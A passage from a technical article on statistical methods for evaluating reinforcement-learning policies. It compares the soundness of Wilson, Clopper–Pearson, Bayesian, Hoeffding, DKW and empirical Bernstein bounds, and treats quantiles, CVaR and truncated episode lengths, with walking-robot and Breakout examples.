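so it measures the spread under the candidate value of p and not under the observed rate. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose solutions are the two ends of the interval. With no failures, the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$ and no longer shrinks to a point.

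This has made it a popular replacement for the Wald interval for evaluating AI systems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes it as an improvement for small samples. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the paper's reported rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents' success rates because its coverage is near the stated level even with three rollouts and rates near 0 or 1.

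Coverage is near the stated level on average, but not for every failure probability p. If p is 0.0017 and the evaluator runs 100 episodes, a single failure puts the whole nominal 95% interval above p. At least one failure occurs 16% of the time, so coverage is 84%. These errors make the policy look worse than it is, which is less dangerous than making it look better. But one-sided upper bounds can also be too low, which makes the policy look safer than it is. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% Wilson upper bound is 0.0027. A policy with a failure probability of 0.0028 gets through 1,000 episodes without a failure 6.1% of the time, so the bound is wrong more often than the permitted 5%. An evaluator who only wants a rough idea of the uncertainty may reasonably ignore such a small excess, but it means the method is not sound.

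Several variants adjust the Wilson interval to improve its coverage. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) tested them on every sample size up to 100 and every p from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The best variant reached 95% coverage for only 75% of those combinations.

The best-known adjustment is the continuity correction, which widens the interval to allow for the fact that K is a whole number. The upper end becomes

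$$\frac{2n\hat p+z^2+1+z\sqrt{z^2-\frac1n+4n\hat p(1-\hat p)-(4\hat p-2)}}{2(n+z^2)}.$$

According to *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021), the correction makes the Wilson interval less prone to error at one end and even more conservative at the other.

Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed this version in a theorem as having guaranteed coverage. Budde and colleagues, who include all three, first repeated the claim and later withdrew it. They now classify the method as unsound because its coverage can fall short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, if p is 0.0003 and the evaluator runs 100 episodes, a nominal 99% interval misses p 3% of the time, again by making the policy look too dangerous.

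The next table compares the methods at 95% confidence. The third column gives the number of episodes that guarantees a two-sided interval no wider than ±0.01, whatever the failure rate. The last column gives the one-sided upper bound on p after 1,000 episodes without a failure.

| Method | Sound | Episodes for ±0.01 | Bound after 1,000 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | no | 9,604 | 0 |
| Wilson | no | 9,600 | 0.0027 |
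| Wilson with continuity correction | no | 9,700 | 0.0036 |
| Okamoto | yes | 18,445 | 0.039 |
| Clopper–Pearson | yes | 9,701 | 0.0030 |

The figures of 18,445 and 9,701 come from Budde and colleagues, and 9,700 comes from an earlier version of their paper. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the Clopper–Pearson and corrected Wilson intervals are widest when exactly half the episodes fail, so these numbers cover the worst case. In that case, a sound interval needs only 97 more episodes than a Wald interval, about 1% more. If 1% of the 9,701 episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about ±0.002.

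A margin of ±0.01 is a sensible target for a policy that fails a fifth of the time, but it is too wide to be much use for one that fails once in a thousand episodes. For a policy that fails so rarely, an evaluator would do better to choose the largest acceptable failure probability and plan the evaluation around it.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution over p and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution, which makes the update trivial. If the prior has parameters a and b, and k of n episodes fail, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The 95th percentile of the posterior is an upper credible bound, meaning that p lies below it with probability 95%, given the prior and the data.

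The main argument for this approach is that someone deciding whether to use a robot wants to know how likely it is to be reliable enough, and a confidence level does not give that probability. A prior can also include information from earlier versions of the policy or from similar policies, which matters when it is hard to run many episodes.

The answer depends on the prior, though, especially when there are few or no failures. Two common choices are the uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats all values of p as equally plausible, and the Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the probability that the robot's survival probability exceeds 0.999 is 63% with the uniform prior and 84% with the Jeffreys prior. The 95% upper bounds on p are 0.0030 and 0.0019, respectively. With 20 failures in 1,000 episodes, the bounds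 are 0.029 and 0.028, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

The beta formula for the Clopper–Pearson bound shows how much a prior assumes. When none of n episodes fails, a beta prior with parameters 1 and b gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound for n + b episodes without failure. The uniform prior therefore adds one imaginary episode without failure, which is harmless. A prior with parameters 1 and 1,000 adds a thousand. The evaluator can defend adding them if they represent real experience with a similar robot, but not if they only reflect optimism.

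Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for systems in general, though they accept them where a prior is known. A 95% credible bound is correct 95% of the time if the policy's failure probability p really is drawn from the prior. That coverage is an average over all the policies the prior allows, and the bound may do much worse for the one being tested. A policy with p = 0.002, for example, gets through 1,000 episodes without a failure 13.5% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys bound of 0.0019 is wrong. The average is still 95% because the bound is never wrong for policies with p below 0.0019.

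Defenders can reply that an evaluator sometimes wants a guarantee on average. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* describes methods whose coverage is right only on average as preferable for some applications. A company that tests hundreds of policies a year could build its prior from records of how earlier ones performed. About 95% of its bounds would then be correct, and it would run fewer episodes than Clopper–Pearson requires, because that method guarantees coverage even for values of p that the company rarely encounters.

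This reply is convincing when such records exist and the new policy resembles the old ones. It is much weaker when the policy is of a new kind or comes from a vendor who benefits from an optimistic prior. People most want a safety test in these cases, and a sound bound is then a better basis for a decision than a posterior probability. An evaluator can still report the posterior beside the bound if they state the prior.

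### What existing tools compute

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, which are programs designed to give statistical guarantees.

Eight of the tools can estimate a probability from a number of episodes chosen in advance, and five of those use a sound method by default. Three of the five (C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the then-current version of modes) use Okamoto's bound, so their intervals are valid but wider than necessary. Only Cosmos and Uppaal SMC use Clopper–Pearson. Among the three tools whose default is not sound, Sbip uses the normal interval, Prism uses a similar interval based on Student's t distribution, and Fig uses the Wilson interval without a continuity correction.

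Ten tools let the user choose the width of the interval, and the tool then decides how many episodes to run. Only two, Plasma Lab and Sbip, are sound in this mode, and both use Okamoto's bound. Most of the others recalculate an interval as results arrive and stop once it is narrow enough. Uppaal SMC does this with Clopper–Pearson intervals and loses their guarantee, because the decision to stop depends on the results. Two tools use a method by Chen that has not been observed to exceed the stated error rate, but nobody has proved it sound. No tool in the survey used a method that was both sound and efficient in this mode.

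The survey covers default settings, and some tools offer better methods as options. Budde and colleagues, who help develop the tool modes, have since made Clopper–Pearson the default in both of its operating modes. When the user specifies an interval width, the tool calculates the worst-case number of episodes before starting and does not stop early.

PyDSMC, a tool for reinforcement learning by Gros and colleagues, includes Clopper–Pearson but uses unsound methods by default. Gros and colleagues say they keep these defaults because they are widely used and need fewer episodes. In their experiments, Clopper–Pearson needed about twice as many episodes as the normal interval. Most of that difference probably comes from planning for the worst case, in which half the episodes fail, because the two methods need almost the same number when half do fail. When the number of episodes is already fixed,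 switching to Clopper–Pearson requires no extra simulation, since it uses the same count of failures.

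## How is mean reward bounded?

A survival outcome is always 0 or 1, which limits how far one unseen episode can move the average. Returns have no such built-in limit, and without one, no number of episodes can guarantee the coverage of an interval for the mean.

Suppose a policy returns 10 in each of 1,000 episodes, and a method gives 12 as an upper bound on its mean return. A second policy also returns 10 almost every time, but returns a million with probability 1 in 10,000, so its mean is about 110. In 90% of 1,000-episode evaluations, the large return never occurs. The data are then identical to the first policy's, so the method gives the same bound of 12, which is too low. A more cautious method that gives a bound of 1,000 fails in the same way if the rare return is a hundred million. Running more episodes doesn't help, because the large return can be even rarer.

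Budde and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that no method can give a meaningful upper bound on the mean of an unlimited quantity. Vincent and colleagues, who work with costs instead of rewards, admit that requiring one upper bound to compute another may seem circular. But the known limit can be very crude, and the bound computed from the data is then much tighter. If penalties are unlimited, a disaster too rare to appear in the test may put the policy's true mean far below any lower bound the evaluator reports.

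A lower bound on the mean requires only a known minimum return, and an upper bound requires only a known maximum. An evaluator who wants to know that a policy is good enough therefore doesn't need to know the maximum. Another option is to assume that extreme returns are no more common than under a normal distribution with a stated spread. But the evaluator can't confirm this assumption from the data, since the second policy's first 1,000 returns would usually show no sign of extreme returns.

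The walking robot is an easy case, because its return always lies between 0 and 1,000.

### Normal and Student's t intervals

The textbook interval for a mean is

$$\bar X\pm z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where s is the sample standard deviation and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent returns is approximately normal. Student's t interval replaces z with a slightly larger number to allow for error in s. With 10 episodes the number is 2.26, and with 1,000 it is 1.96 again. The t interval is exact if the returns themselves are normally distributed, which they rarely are when some episodes end in a fall and others don't.

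Neither method needs a known range, but neither is sound. Budde and colleagues show this with a return that is 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 1. They computed a nominal 95% normal interval from each batch of 500 episodes, and only about 39% of the intervals contained the true mean.

The probability that 500 episodes include no large return is $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$. Every return in such a batch is 0, so the interval has zero width, as it does for a batch without falls, and misses the true mean of 1. With one large return, the sample mean is 2 and the interval runs from about −1.9 to 5.9, which contains the true mean. Intervals from batches with two, three or four large returns also contain it. Coverage is therefore almost exactly the probability of seeing the large return at least once. Student's t doesn't help when every return is 0, because the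 standard error it multiplies is zero.

With the sign reversed, the policy usually breaks even but loses 1,000 points in one episode out of 1,000. In 61% of evaluations, the report would show a mean of 0 with no uncertainty. Coverage improves slowly with more episodes, to about 80% with 3,000 and 93% with 10,000.

Budde and colleagues tested the textbook intervals on 44 less contrived cases from a standard verification benchmark, mostly models of communication protocols and scheduling. For each case they computed a 95% interval from 1,000 runs and repeated this 5,000 times. Coverage averaged 94.6% for the normal interval and 94.7% for Student's t, with worst cases of 90.8% and 90.2%. Measured coverage was below 95% in 31 cases for the normal interval and 32 for Student's t, but about 22 would fall slightly below by chance even if the true coverage were exactly 95%. The shortfall was statistically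 significant in ten cases for the normal interval and nine for Student's t, while chance would explain only one or two.

On these problems, the textbook intervals were wrong at most about twice as often as they should have been, which many evaluators would accept. It is harder to tell whether a new policy resembles these test cases or the example with 39% coverage, because a batch of returns without any disasters looks reassuring either way.

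### Hoeffding's inequality

If every return must lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr(\bar X-\mu\ge\varepsilon)\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a lower bound on the mean:

$$\ell=\bar X-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a two-sided interval, ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The inequality holds for any distribution of returns within the range and any number of episodes. The episodes must be independent, but they needn't follow the same distribution. If conditions drift during the test, the bound applies to the average of the episodes' expected returns.

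This generality makes the intervals wide. Like Okamoto's bound, the formula does not use the observed spread, so it must hold in the worst case, which here is half the returns at a and half at b. The walking robot's returns may differ by only a few points between episodes, but with 1,000 episodes the 95% lower bound is still 38.7 points below the average.

One of Budde and colleagues' test cases estimates the average number of draws needed to complete a set of coupons, which is about six. They cut off the count at 200 draws because Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded range. With 1,000 runs, the normal interval was ±0.15 and the Hoeffding interval was ±8.59, a margin larger than the mean itself. Across all 44 cases, the Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in every repetition, although a 95% interval may miss it one time in twenty. They are this wide because they must also cover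 distributions that don't occur in these problems.

### A band around the whole distribution

A tighter method begins by bounding the entire distribution of returns. Let F(x) be the probability that a return is at most x, and let $\hat F(x)$ be the proportion of observed returns that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, states that

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

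Here sup is the largest gap between the two curves at any x. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0136, so the observed proportion of returns below a threshold is within 1.36 percentage points of the true probability for all thresholds at once. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this bound requires the episodes to be identically distributed as well as independent.

To get a lower bound on the mean, the evaluator looks for the worst distribution that still fits inside the band. It is the observed one with the highest fraction ε of the returns moved down to the minimum a. The upper bound comes from moving the lowest fraction ε up to the maximum b. Vincent and colleagues give an explicit one-sided formula for costs. Rewritten for returns sorted from highest to lowest, $X_{[1]}\ge\dots\ge X_{[n]}$, it is

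$$\ell=\varepsilon a+\left(\frac kn-\varepsilon\right)X_{[k]}+\frac1n\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}X_{[i]},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where k is the smallest whole number with k/n ≥ ε. The middle term is there because nε is usually not a whole number, so one return has to be split. The formula holds for error rates up to one half.

Gros and colleagues used the two-sided version to evaluate a policy for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of blocks. Scores lie between 0 and 864. Over 10,000 games the policy averaged 25.81 with a standard deviation of 15.41, and the 95% DKW interval was 24.84 to 37.54. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 14.1 to 37.5 for the same data.

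The DKW interval is lopsided because the policy's scores are all near the bottom of the range. For the lower bound, the calculation changes the scores of the best 136 or so games to 0. The published bound implies that those games averaged about 71 points, so this lowers the overall mean by only 0.97 points. For the upper bound, it changes the scores of the worst 136 games to 864. Those games must have scored almost nothing, so this adds $0.0136\times 864\approx 11.7$ points to the mean, just as in Hoeffding's formula. The band allows for 1.36% of games ending with a perfect score, however unlikely this seems for a policy that averages 26.

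This asymmetry suits someone who wants to know whether the policy is at least good enough, because the lower bound is less than a point below the observed mean and the loose upper bound doesn't matter. The asymmetry reverses for a policy that is already close to the maximum. Suppose the walking robot completes 980 of 1,000 episodes and falls after 500 steps in the other 20, for an average return of 990. The DKW lower bound moves the returns of 38.7 perfect episodes down to 0, which gives 951.3, the same as the Hoeffding bound.

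Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval and can be as little as half as wide. In their 44 test cases, this time with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as DKW intervals (geometric mean). They explain that their upper bounds on the return were very loose, which favours DKW. As in Breakout, most of the improvement was in the lower limit.

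DKW also gives a lower bound when returns have a known minimum but no maximum, because the lower bound doesn't depend on b. Budde and colleagues prove that this bound converges to the true mean as the number of episodes grows. In their tests, the gap between the bound and the true mean shrank by a factor of 2.6 on average with each tenfold increase in episodes.

In Budde and colleagues' survey of 11 statistical model checkers, five could estimate an expected reward from a fixed number of runs. Of these, only Cosmos and Plasma Lab used a sound method, Hoeffding's inequality, and only when the reward had an obvious upper limit. Otherwise, Cosmos used the normal interval and Plasma Lab printed the estimate with no interval. Budde and colleagues have since made DKW the default in the model checker modes when the number of runs is fixed.

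### Using the observed spread

The normal interval is narrow because it uses the spread of the returns, and Hoeffding's inequality is sound because it uses their range. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, from 2009, uses both:

$$\ell=\bar X-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7(b-a)\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The term with s resembles the normal margin and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term with the range accounts for rare returns that the sample may have missed, and it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. With ten times as many episodes, the range term is about ten times smaller, while Hoeffding's margin is only about three times smaller.

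Budde and colleagues recommend Hoeffding's inequality over the older inequalities of Bennett and Bernstein, which require the true variance. An evaluator doesn't know the variance, and substituting the largest value the range allows gives a looser bound than Hoeffding's. This objection doesn't apply to the empirical version, which uses the sample variance instead and adjusts the constants to compensate.

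For the Breakout data, empirical Bernstein gives an interval of 24.47 to 27.15, which is 2.7 points wide, compared with 12.7 for DKW. The empirical Bernstein lower end is slightly below that of DKW. The next table compares the methods on this example and on the robot that falls in 20 of 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Sound, given a correct range | Breakout, 95% interval | Walking robot, 95% lower bound |
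|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or Student's t | no | 25.51 to 26.11 | 986.4 |
| Hoeffding | yes | 14.08 to 37.54 | 951.3 |
| DKW | yes | 24.84 to 37.54 | 951.3 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 24.47 to 27.15 | 975.4 |

Empirical Bernstein isn't always the best choice. With fewer than about 50 episodes, its range term alone exceeds Hoeffding's whole margin for a 95% lower bound. It is also wider when the standard deviation is close to half the range, as when a policy completes the task about half the time and otherwise gets nothing. In that case the return takes only two values, and Clopper–Pearson is better than any of these bounds. An evaluator who computes several bounds and keeps the most favourable one has to divide δ among them first. Newer bounds derived from betting strategies are often tighter still.

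### Where the range comes from

The range of returns has to come from the rules of the task, not from the lowest and highest returns in the data, because more extreme returns may not have appeared yet. In the example with a rare return of 1,000, the observed range is zero in 61% of batches.

If each step's reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, an undiscounted return over H steps is at most $Hr_{\max}$, and a discounted return is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ even without a horizon. These limits are easy to compute but often far above anything the policy could achieve. Some tasks have no obvious limit. Gros and colleagues assumed no bounds on the returns of their simulated robots, so no sound method was available for them.

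Undiscounted returns without a horizon are harder to bound. Budde and colleagues show that a limit on the influence of very long runs can be computed from the number of states, the largest reward and the smallest transition probability. But even for a model with five states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05, the evaluator would have to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps. They describe the result as a proof that such a bound is possible, not as a practical method.

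A correct but overly wide range can make a guarantee useless. GS and colleagues evaluated a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal while random noise disturbs its actions. The policy's mean return over 10,000 episodes was 26.45, but the guaranteed lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality was −273.54.

The range they used can be worked out from these two numbers. The margin is 299.99. With nine noise settings, δ is again 0.1/9, so the formula gives

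$$b-a=\frac{299.99}{\sqrt{\ln(90)/20{,}000}}\approx 20{,}000.$$

Their appendix confirms this. For a simulated car tested in 12 settings, the mean return was 23.58 and the lower bound was −285.85. With δ = 0.1/12, the margin of 309.43 again implies a range of 20,000.

An equally wide range had little effect for a four-legged robot in the same study, whose mean return was 2,880.78 with a lower bound of 2,580.78. For the goal task, the same margin of 300 is more than ten times the mean. The bound on safety costs is tighter because the range is narrower. The car's average cost was 28.88 with an upper bound of 43.88, a margin that implies a range of only 1,000. This bound came from the same method and number of episodes as the goal task's reward bound, but only the cost bound is informative.

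Switching to empirical Bernstein would help a great deal without solving the problem. With a range of 20,000, the range term alone is

$$\frac{7\times 20{,}000\times\ln(180)}{3\times 9{,}999}\approx 24.2.$$

The guaranteed mean would rise from −273.54 to about 2.2, before subtracting an allowance for the spread of the returns. The deduction for their range would still be more than 90% of the observed mean.

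An evaluator can reduce this loss by treating extreme returns separately. Suppose the lowest possible return in the goal task is −10,000, and the evaluator decides before the test to count every return below −100 as −100 and every return above 100 as 100. The clipped returns have a range of only 200, so the range term for their mean is about 0.3. Lowering the high returns can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound stays valid. Raising the low returns can increase the mean by at most 9,900 times the probability of a return below −100, so the evaluator has to subtract that amount. If no such return occurs in 10,000 episodes, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that probability is about 0.0005, so the deduction is about 5.1 points. With half of δ for each part, the total is roughly 5.4 points instead of 24.2, before the allowance for spread.

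Most of those 5.4 points are needed because ten thousand episodes can't rule out a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 10,000 points. Clipping without the deduction gives a valid bound for the clipped return, but not necessarily for the original one. Vincent and colleagues mention this kind of clipping as a simple way to create a range.

The range is often wider than necessary because nobody calculated it carefully. Gros and colleagues state a range of −999 to 100 for the task in which a car has to get up a hill. But the penalty is at most 0.1 points per step and an episode lasts at most 999 steps, so the return can't fall below −99.9, and the stated range is 5.5 times as wide as it should be. They used a sequential version of empirical Bernstein, which needed 31,000 episodes to be precise enough, although the standard deviation was only 0.49 points. With so little spread, the range determines nearly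 the whole margin, so the correct range would have cut the number of episodes to roughly a fifth.

A range that is too narrow is worse, because it voids the guarantee. For a driving task with traffic, the same paper states that returns lie between −100 and 150, but reports a mean of 208.79, which is impossible if the maximum is 150. Under the reward rules, the agent receives 150 points for reaching the goal line and up to 100 more for passing intermediate goals, so the true maximum is 250. Gros and colleagues mark this result as coming from a sound method, but if the software used the stated range, the soundness proof doesn't apply to the reported interval of 203.56 to 214.0.

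The interval may well be correct anyway, because it uses about 23,000 episodes and is roughly four times as wide as a normal interval for the same data. The mistake was visible only because the mean was outside the stated range. If the policy had scored 120 on average, nobody could have spotted the error from the results. Evaluation software can guard against this mistake by stopping with an error whenever a return falls outside the stated range, although this catches only violations that occur during the test.

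### Quantiles and the worst episodes

Suppose one walking robot falls on the first step in 1% of episodes and otherwise lasts 1,000 steps, while another always falls after 990 steps. Both average about 990 steps, so a bound on the mean can't distinguish them, however narrow it is. Vincent and colleagues therefore also bound two measures of risk from finance that investors use to limit losses.

Financial analysts call a quantile of the return the value at risk. The 5% quantile is the smallest return x for which at least 5% of episodes return x or less. If it is 800, the policy scores at least 800 in at least 95% of episodes. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. Vincent and colleagues define both measures for the highest costs, which correspond to the lowest returns.

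Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, show that the DKW band gives bounds on both the mean and quantiles. To bound a quantile, the evaluator finds where the band's upper and lower edges cross the chosen level. This doesn't require a known range, because a quantile stays the same however extreme the returns beyond it are. In one example, a model of an embedded control system, the software could not find a lower limit for the quantity of interest, so it gave no DKW interval for the mean. It still bounded the 30% quantile between 0.15 and 0.19 after 1,000 runs.

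These bounds all come from the same band, so they hold simultaneously without dividing δ among them. The evaluator can choose the quantile after seeing the data, or report twenty quantiles. In a version of the coupon problem with 15 coupons to collect, 1,000 runs give a lower bound of 11.82 draws on the mean. They also place the 30% quantile between 10 and 11 draws, and the average of the lowest 30% between 7.28 and 9.21. The mean gets no upper bound because the number of draws has no maximum.

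If only one quantile matters and the evaluator chooses it beforehand, a binomial method gives a much tighter bound. Each return has at most a 5% chance of falling below the true 5% quantile, so the number that do can be bounded with a binomial distribution, much as for survival. With 1,000 episodes, the 39th lowest return is a valid 95% lower bound on the 5% quantile, while the one-sided DKW band gives the 12th lowest. Vincent and colleagues use the binomial method for this reason. They note that it dates back to 1945 and that many practitioners seem not to know it.

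The binomial method also requires a minimum number of episodes. A 95% lower bound on the 5% quantile needs at least 59, and with exactly 59 the bound is the lowest return. For the 1% quantile the minimum is 299, which is also the number of episodes without a failure needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. The two calculations are the same if the evaluator defines failure as a return below a fixed threshold.

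A quantile does not measure how bad the returns below it are. The robot that falls on the first step in 1% of episodes has a 5% quantile of 1,000, the best possible value. Its CVaR for the worst 5% is 800, because one fifth of those episodes are immediate falls and the rest are perfect. An evaluator who worries about rare, severe failures would therefore prefer CVaR.

To bound the average of the worst fraction α of returns, sort them from lowest to highest, $X_{(1)}\le\dots\le X_{(n)}$, and let m be n(α − ε) rounded down. With the one-sided ε from before, Vincent and colleagues' formula becomes

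$$\frac1\alpha\left[\varepsilon a+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{m}X_{(i)}+\left(\alpha-\varepsilon-\frac mn\right)X_{(m+1)}\right].$$

The lower bound on the mean of the worst fraction α of returns averages the worst observed returns and gives the remaining weight ε to the worst possible return a. Setting α = 1 gives the lower bound on the overall mean. Because a has weight ε/α instead of ε, setting a too low loosens the bound far more when α is small than it does for the overall mean. The bound is informative only if ε is smaller than α, which at 95% confidence takes about 600 episodes for the worst 5% of returns and about 15,000 for the worst 1%.

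For the robot that falls after 500 steps in 2% of episodes, the true average of the worst 5% of episodes is 800. If exactly 2% of the test episodes end in such a fall, the lower bound on that average is 113 with 1,000 episodes, 555 with 10,000 and 723 with 100,000. Vincent and colleagues also found that bounds on quantiles tended to be tighter than bounds on the mean or CVaR in their robot simulations.

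CVaR doesn't replace the survival probability either. The robot that always falls after 990 steps has a CVaR of 990 for the worst 5%, compared with 800 for the robot that completes 99% of its episodes. This ranking is wrong if any fall is unacceptable, but it may be right if the damage depends on how early the robot falls.

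## How is episode length bounded when some episodes are cut off?

If the walking robot is still upright after 1,000 steps, the simulator stops the episode. The evaluator knows that the robot lasted at least 1,000 steps, but not how much longer it would have stayed up.

An episode terminates if the robot falls and is truncated if it reaches the time limit. Gymnasium, the interface that Towers and colleagues describe, reports termination and truncation separately, but its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them. If a log records only episode lengths, a robot that fell on the last permitted step may look the same as one that was still walking.

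In some tasks, every episode runs to the step limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) gives 1,000 steps as the default limit for a standard set of simulated robots. Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid can end an episode early, for example by falling, but Half Cheetah always continues to the limit, so its episode length is always 1,000 however well it runs.

### What the average length estimates

Let T be the number of steps the robot would complete if nobody stopped it. The recorded length L is the smaller of T and the horizon H. The average recorded length therefore estimates E[L], which statisticians call the restricted mean survival time up to H, rather than E[T], the mean time to failure.

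The robot in the earlier example falls with probability 0.001 at each step, so it survives 100 steps with probability 0.905 and 1,000 steps with probability 0.368. Its mean time to failure is 999 steps, but the recorded episode lengths average only 95 steps when episodes are cut off at 100 steps, and 632 when they are cut off at 1,000.

Leaving out the truncated episodes makes the error worse. The 63% of episodes that end in a fall within 1,000 steps average 417 steps. Running more episodes doesn't fix either average, since the bias of such naive estimates remains however large the data set is (Musta and Patilea, 2026, *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data*).

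The average of 632 is a good estimate if the evaluator reports it as the mean length up to 1,000 steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents. It records the step at which each agent first makes a "claim", which ends its run, and counts agents that never make one as truncated at step 20. The restricted mean is then the average number of steps, out of 20, that agents went without making a claim.

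An average episode length that counts timed-out episodes at the time limit can mislead if the limit isn't reported with it. In *OSCAR* (2026), simulated robots have 3,600 seconds to reach a goal, and a robot that doesn't arrive in time is counted as taking 3,600 seconds. *OSCAR* attributes one method's poor average to this large timeout. A limit of 7,200 seconds would have made that average even worse, unless the extra time let more robots arrive.

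The length L always lies between 0 and H, so the sound methods for mean reward also work for mean length up to H. Gros and colleagues could therefore give sound intervals for the mean length of their simulated robots' episodes, 760 to 799 steps for Ant and 914 to 960 for Humanoid, even though the robots' returns had no known range. Any lower bound on E[L] is also a lower bound on the mean time to failure, because T is never smaller than L.

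### How length and survival are linked

A robot that completes 3 steps has lasted beyond 0, 1 and 2 steps, so its length is the number of values of t that it outlasts. In general, L is the number of values of t from 0 to H − 1 for which L > t. Taking the expected value of this count gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Pr(L>t)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Pr(T>t).$$

The second equality holds because the limit doesn't affect whether an episode lasts beyond t when t is less than H. A graph of these probabilities against t is a survival curve, and the mean length up to H is the area under it. For the robot with a failure chance of 0.001 per step, the sum is

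$$\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.999^{\,t+1}=999\,(1-0.999^{1000})\approx 632.$$

The survival curve never rises, because a robot that completes 600 steps has also completed 500. Every term in the sum is therefore at least the survival probability over the full horizon. If the evaluator has shown that the robot survives 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.97, its mean length is at least 970 steps.

Bounding survival at several horizons gives a tighter result. In the earlier example, a robot falls after 500 steps in 20 of 1,000 episodes and otherwise reaches the limit. Before the test, the evaluator chose ten horizons (100, 200 and so on up to 1,000) and allowed each Clopper–Pearson bound an error rate of 0.005, so that all ten hold together with 95% confidence. The lower bounds on survival are 0.995 at the first five horizons and 0.966 at the other five. Each bound also holds for the 100 steps leading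 up to its horizon, so the mean length is at least 100 × (5 × 0.995 + 5 × 0.966), or about 980 steps, compared with 951 from the DKW bound and 975 from the empirical Bernstein bound.

### Why the curve stops at the horizon

The per-step failure rate, or hazard, is the probability $h_j$ that the robot falls on step j if it has completed all the earlier steps. The probability of completing t steps is the product

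$$\Pr(T\ge t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-h_j).$$

A test with a limit of 1,000 steps provides evidence about $h_1$ to $h_{1000}$ and none about $h_{1001}$. Any statement about longer runs has to assume something about the later rates, usually that the rate stays constant.

That assumption is often implicit in a formula. *PhAIL* lists a formula for the mean time between failures that divides the mean time up to the limit by the proportion of operations not completed by then. The equivalent calculation for the walking robot divides its mean length up to 1,000 steps by the probability of a fall within those steps. If the robot falls at a constant rate, this gives 632/0.632, or about 1,000 steps, which is correct. But if a robot falls on its first step in 5% of episodes and otherwise wears out after exactly 1,500 steps, its mean length up to 1,000 steps is 950, and the formula gives 950/0.05 = 19,000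 steps when the true mean is 1,425.

Failure rates can rise as resources run down. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) simulates an agent whose battery starts at 60 and loses one point per step unless it finds food. At battery level E, the agent survives the next step with probability $\exp(-(E-60)^2/1000)$. An agent that never eats survives its first 10 steps with probability 0.75. If its failure rate then stayed at the average for those 10 steps, it would survive 20 steps with probability 0.57, but the actual probability is 0.08.

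Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. If 5% of starting positions lead to an early fall and the robot walks indefinitely from the others, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.95. Assuming a constant rate of falling would put its probability of surviving 10,000 steps at 0.60, but the true value is still 0.95.

Assuming a constant failure rate has a large effect on the bounds. Suppose a robot completes 100 episodes of 1,000 steps without a fall. With no assumption about later steps, the 95% lower bound on its mean time to failure is 970 steps. If the failure rate is constant, the 100,000 steps count as independent trials, and the bound rises to about 33,000 steps.

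An evaluator who needs to bound survival over 10,000 steps can run longer episodes instead of assuming a constant fall rate. Under that assumption, the 100 short episodes imply a survival probability of at least 0.74 over 10,000 steps. Ten 10,000-step episodes with no falls give the same bound without the assumption, and they take the same amount of simulation.

Training gives another reason not to extrapolate. Towers and colleagues describe a race that ends after a set number of laps. If training treats the finish as a termination, nothing after the line affects the return, so the policy may cross it on a course that leads to a crash. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that policies meant to continue beyond the time limit must be trained with an algorithm that distinguishes termination from reaching the limit. Some policies also receive the remaining time as an input,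 and one such agent in that paper learns to stay in place when too little time is left to reach a goal. Raising the limit changes this input, so it may also change the policy's behaviour during the first 1,000 steps.

### Episodes cut off at different times

If every episode has the same limit, the survival curve at t can be estimated by the proportion of episodes that lasted at least t steps. This no longer works when episodes are cut off at different times, for instance because an operator has to leave or the computing budget runs out.

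The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, estimates each step's failure rate from the episodes still running at that step. If $n_j$ episodes are running at the start of step j and $d_j$ of them fail on it, the estimated probability of completing t steps is
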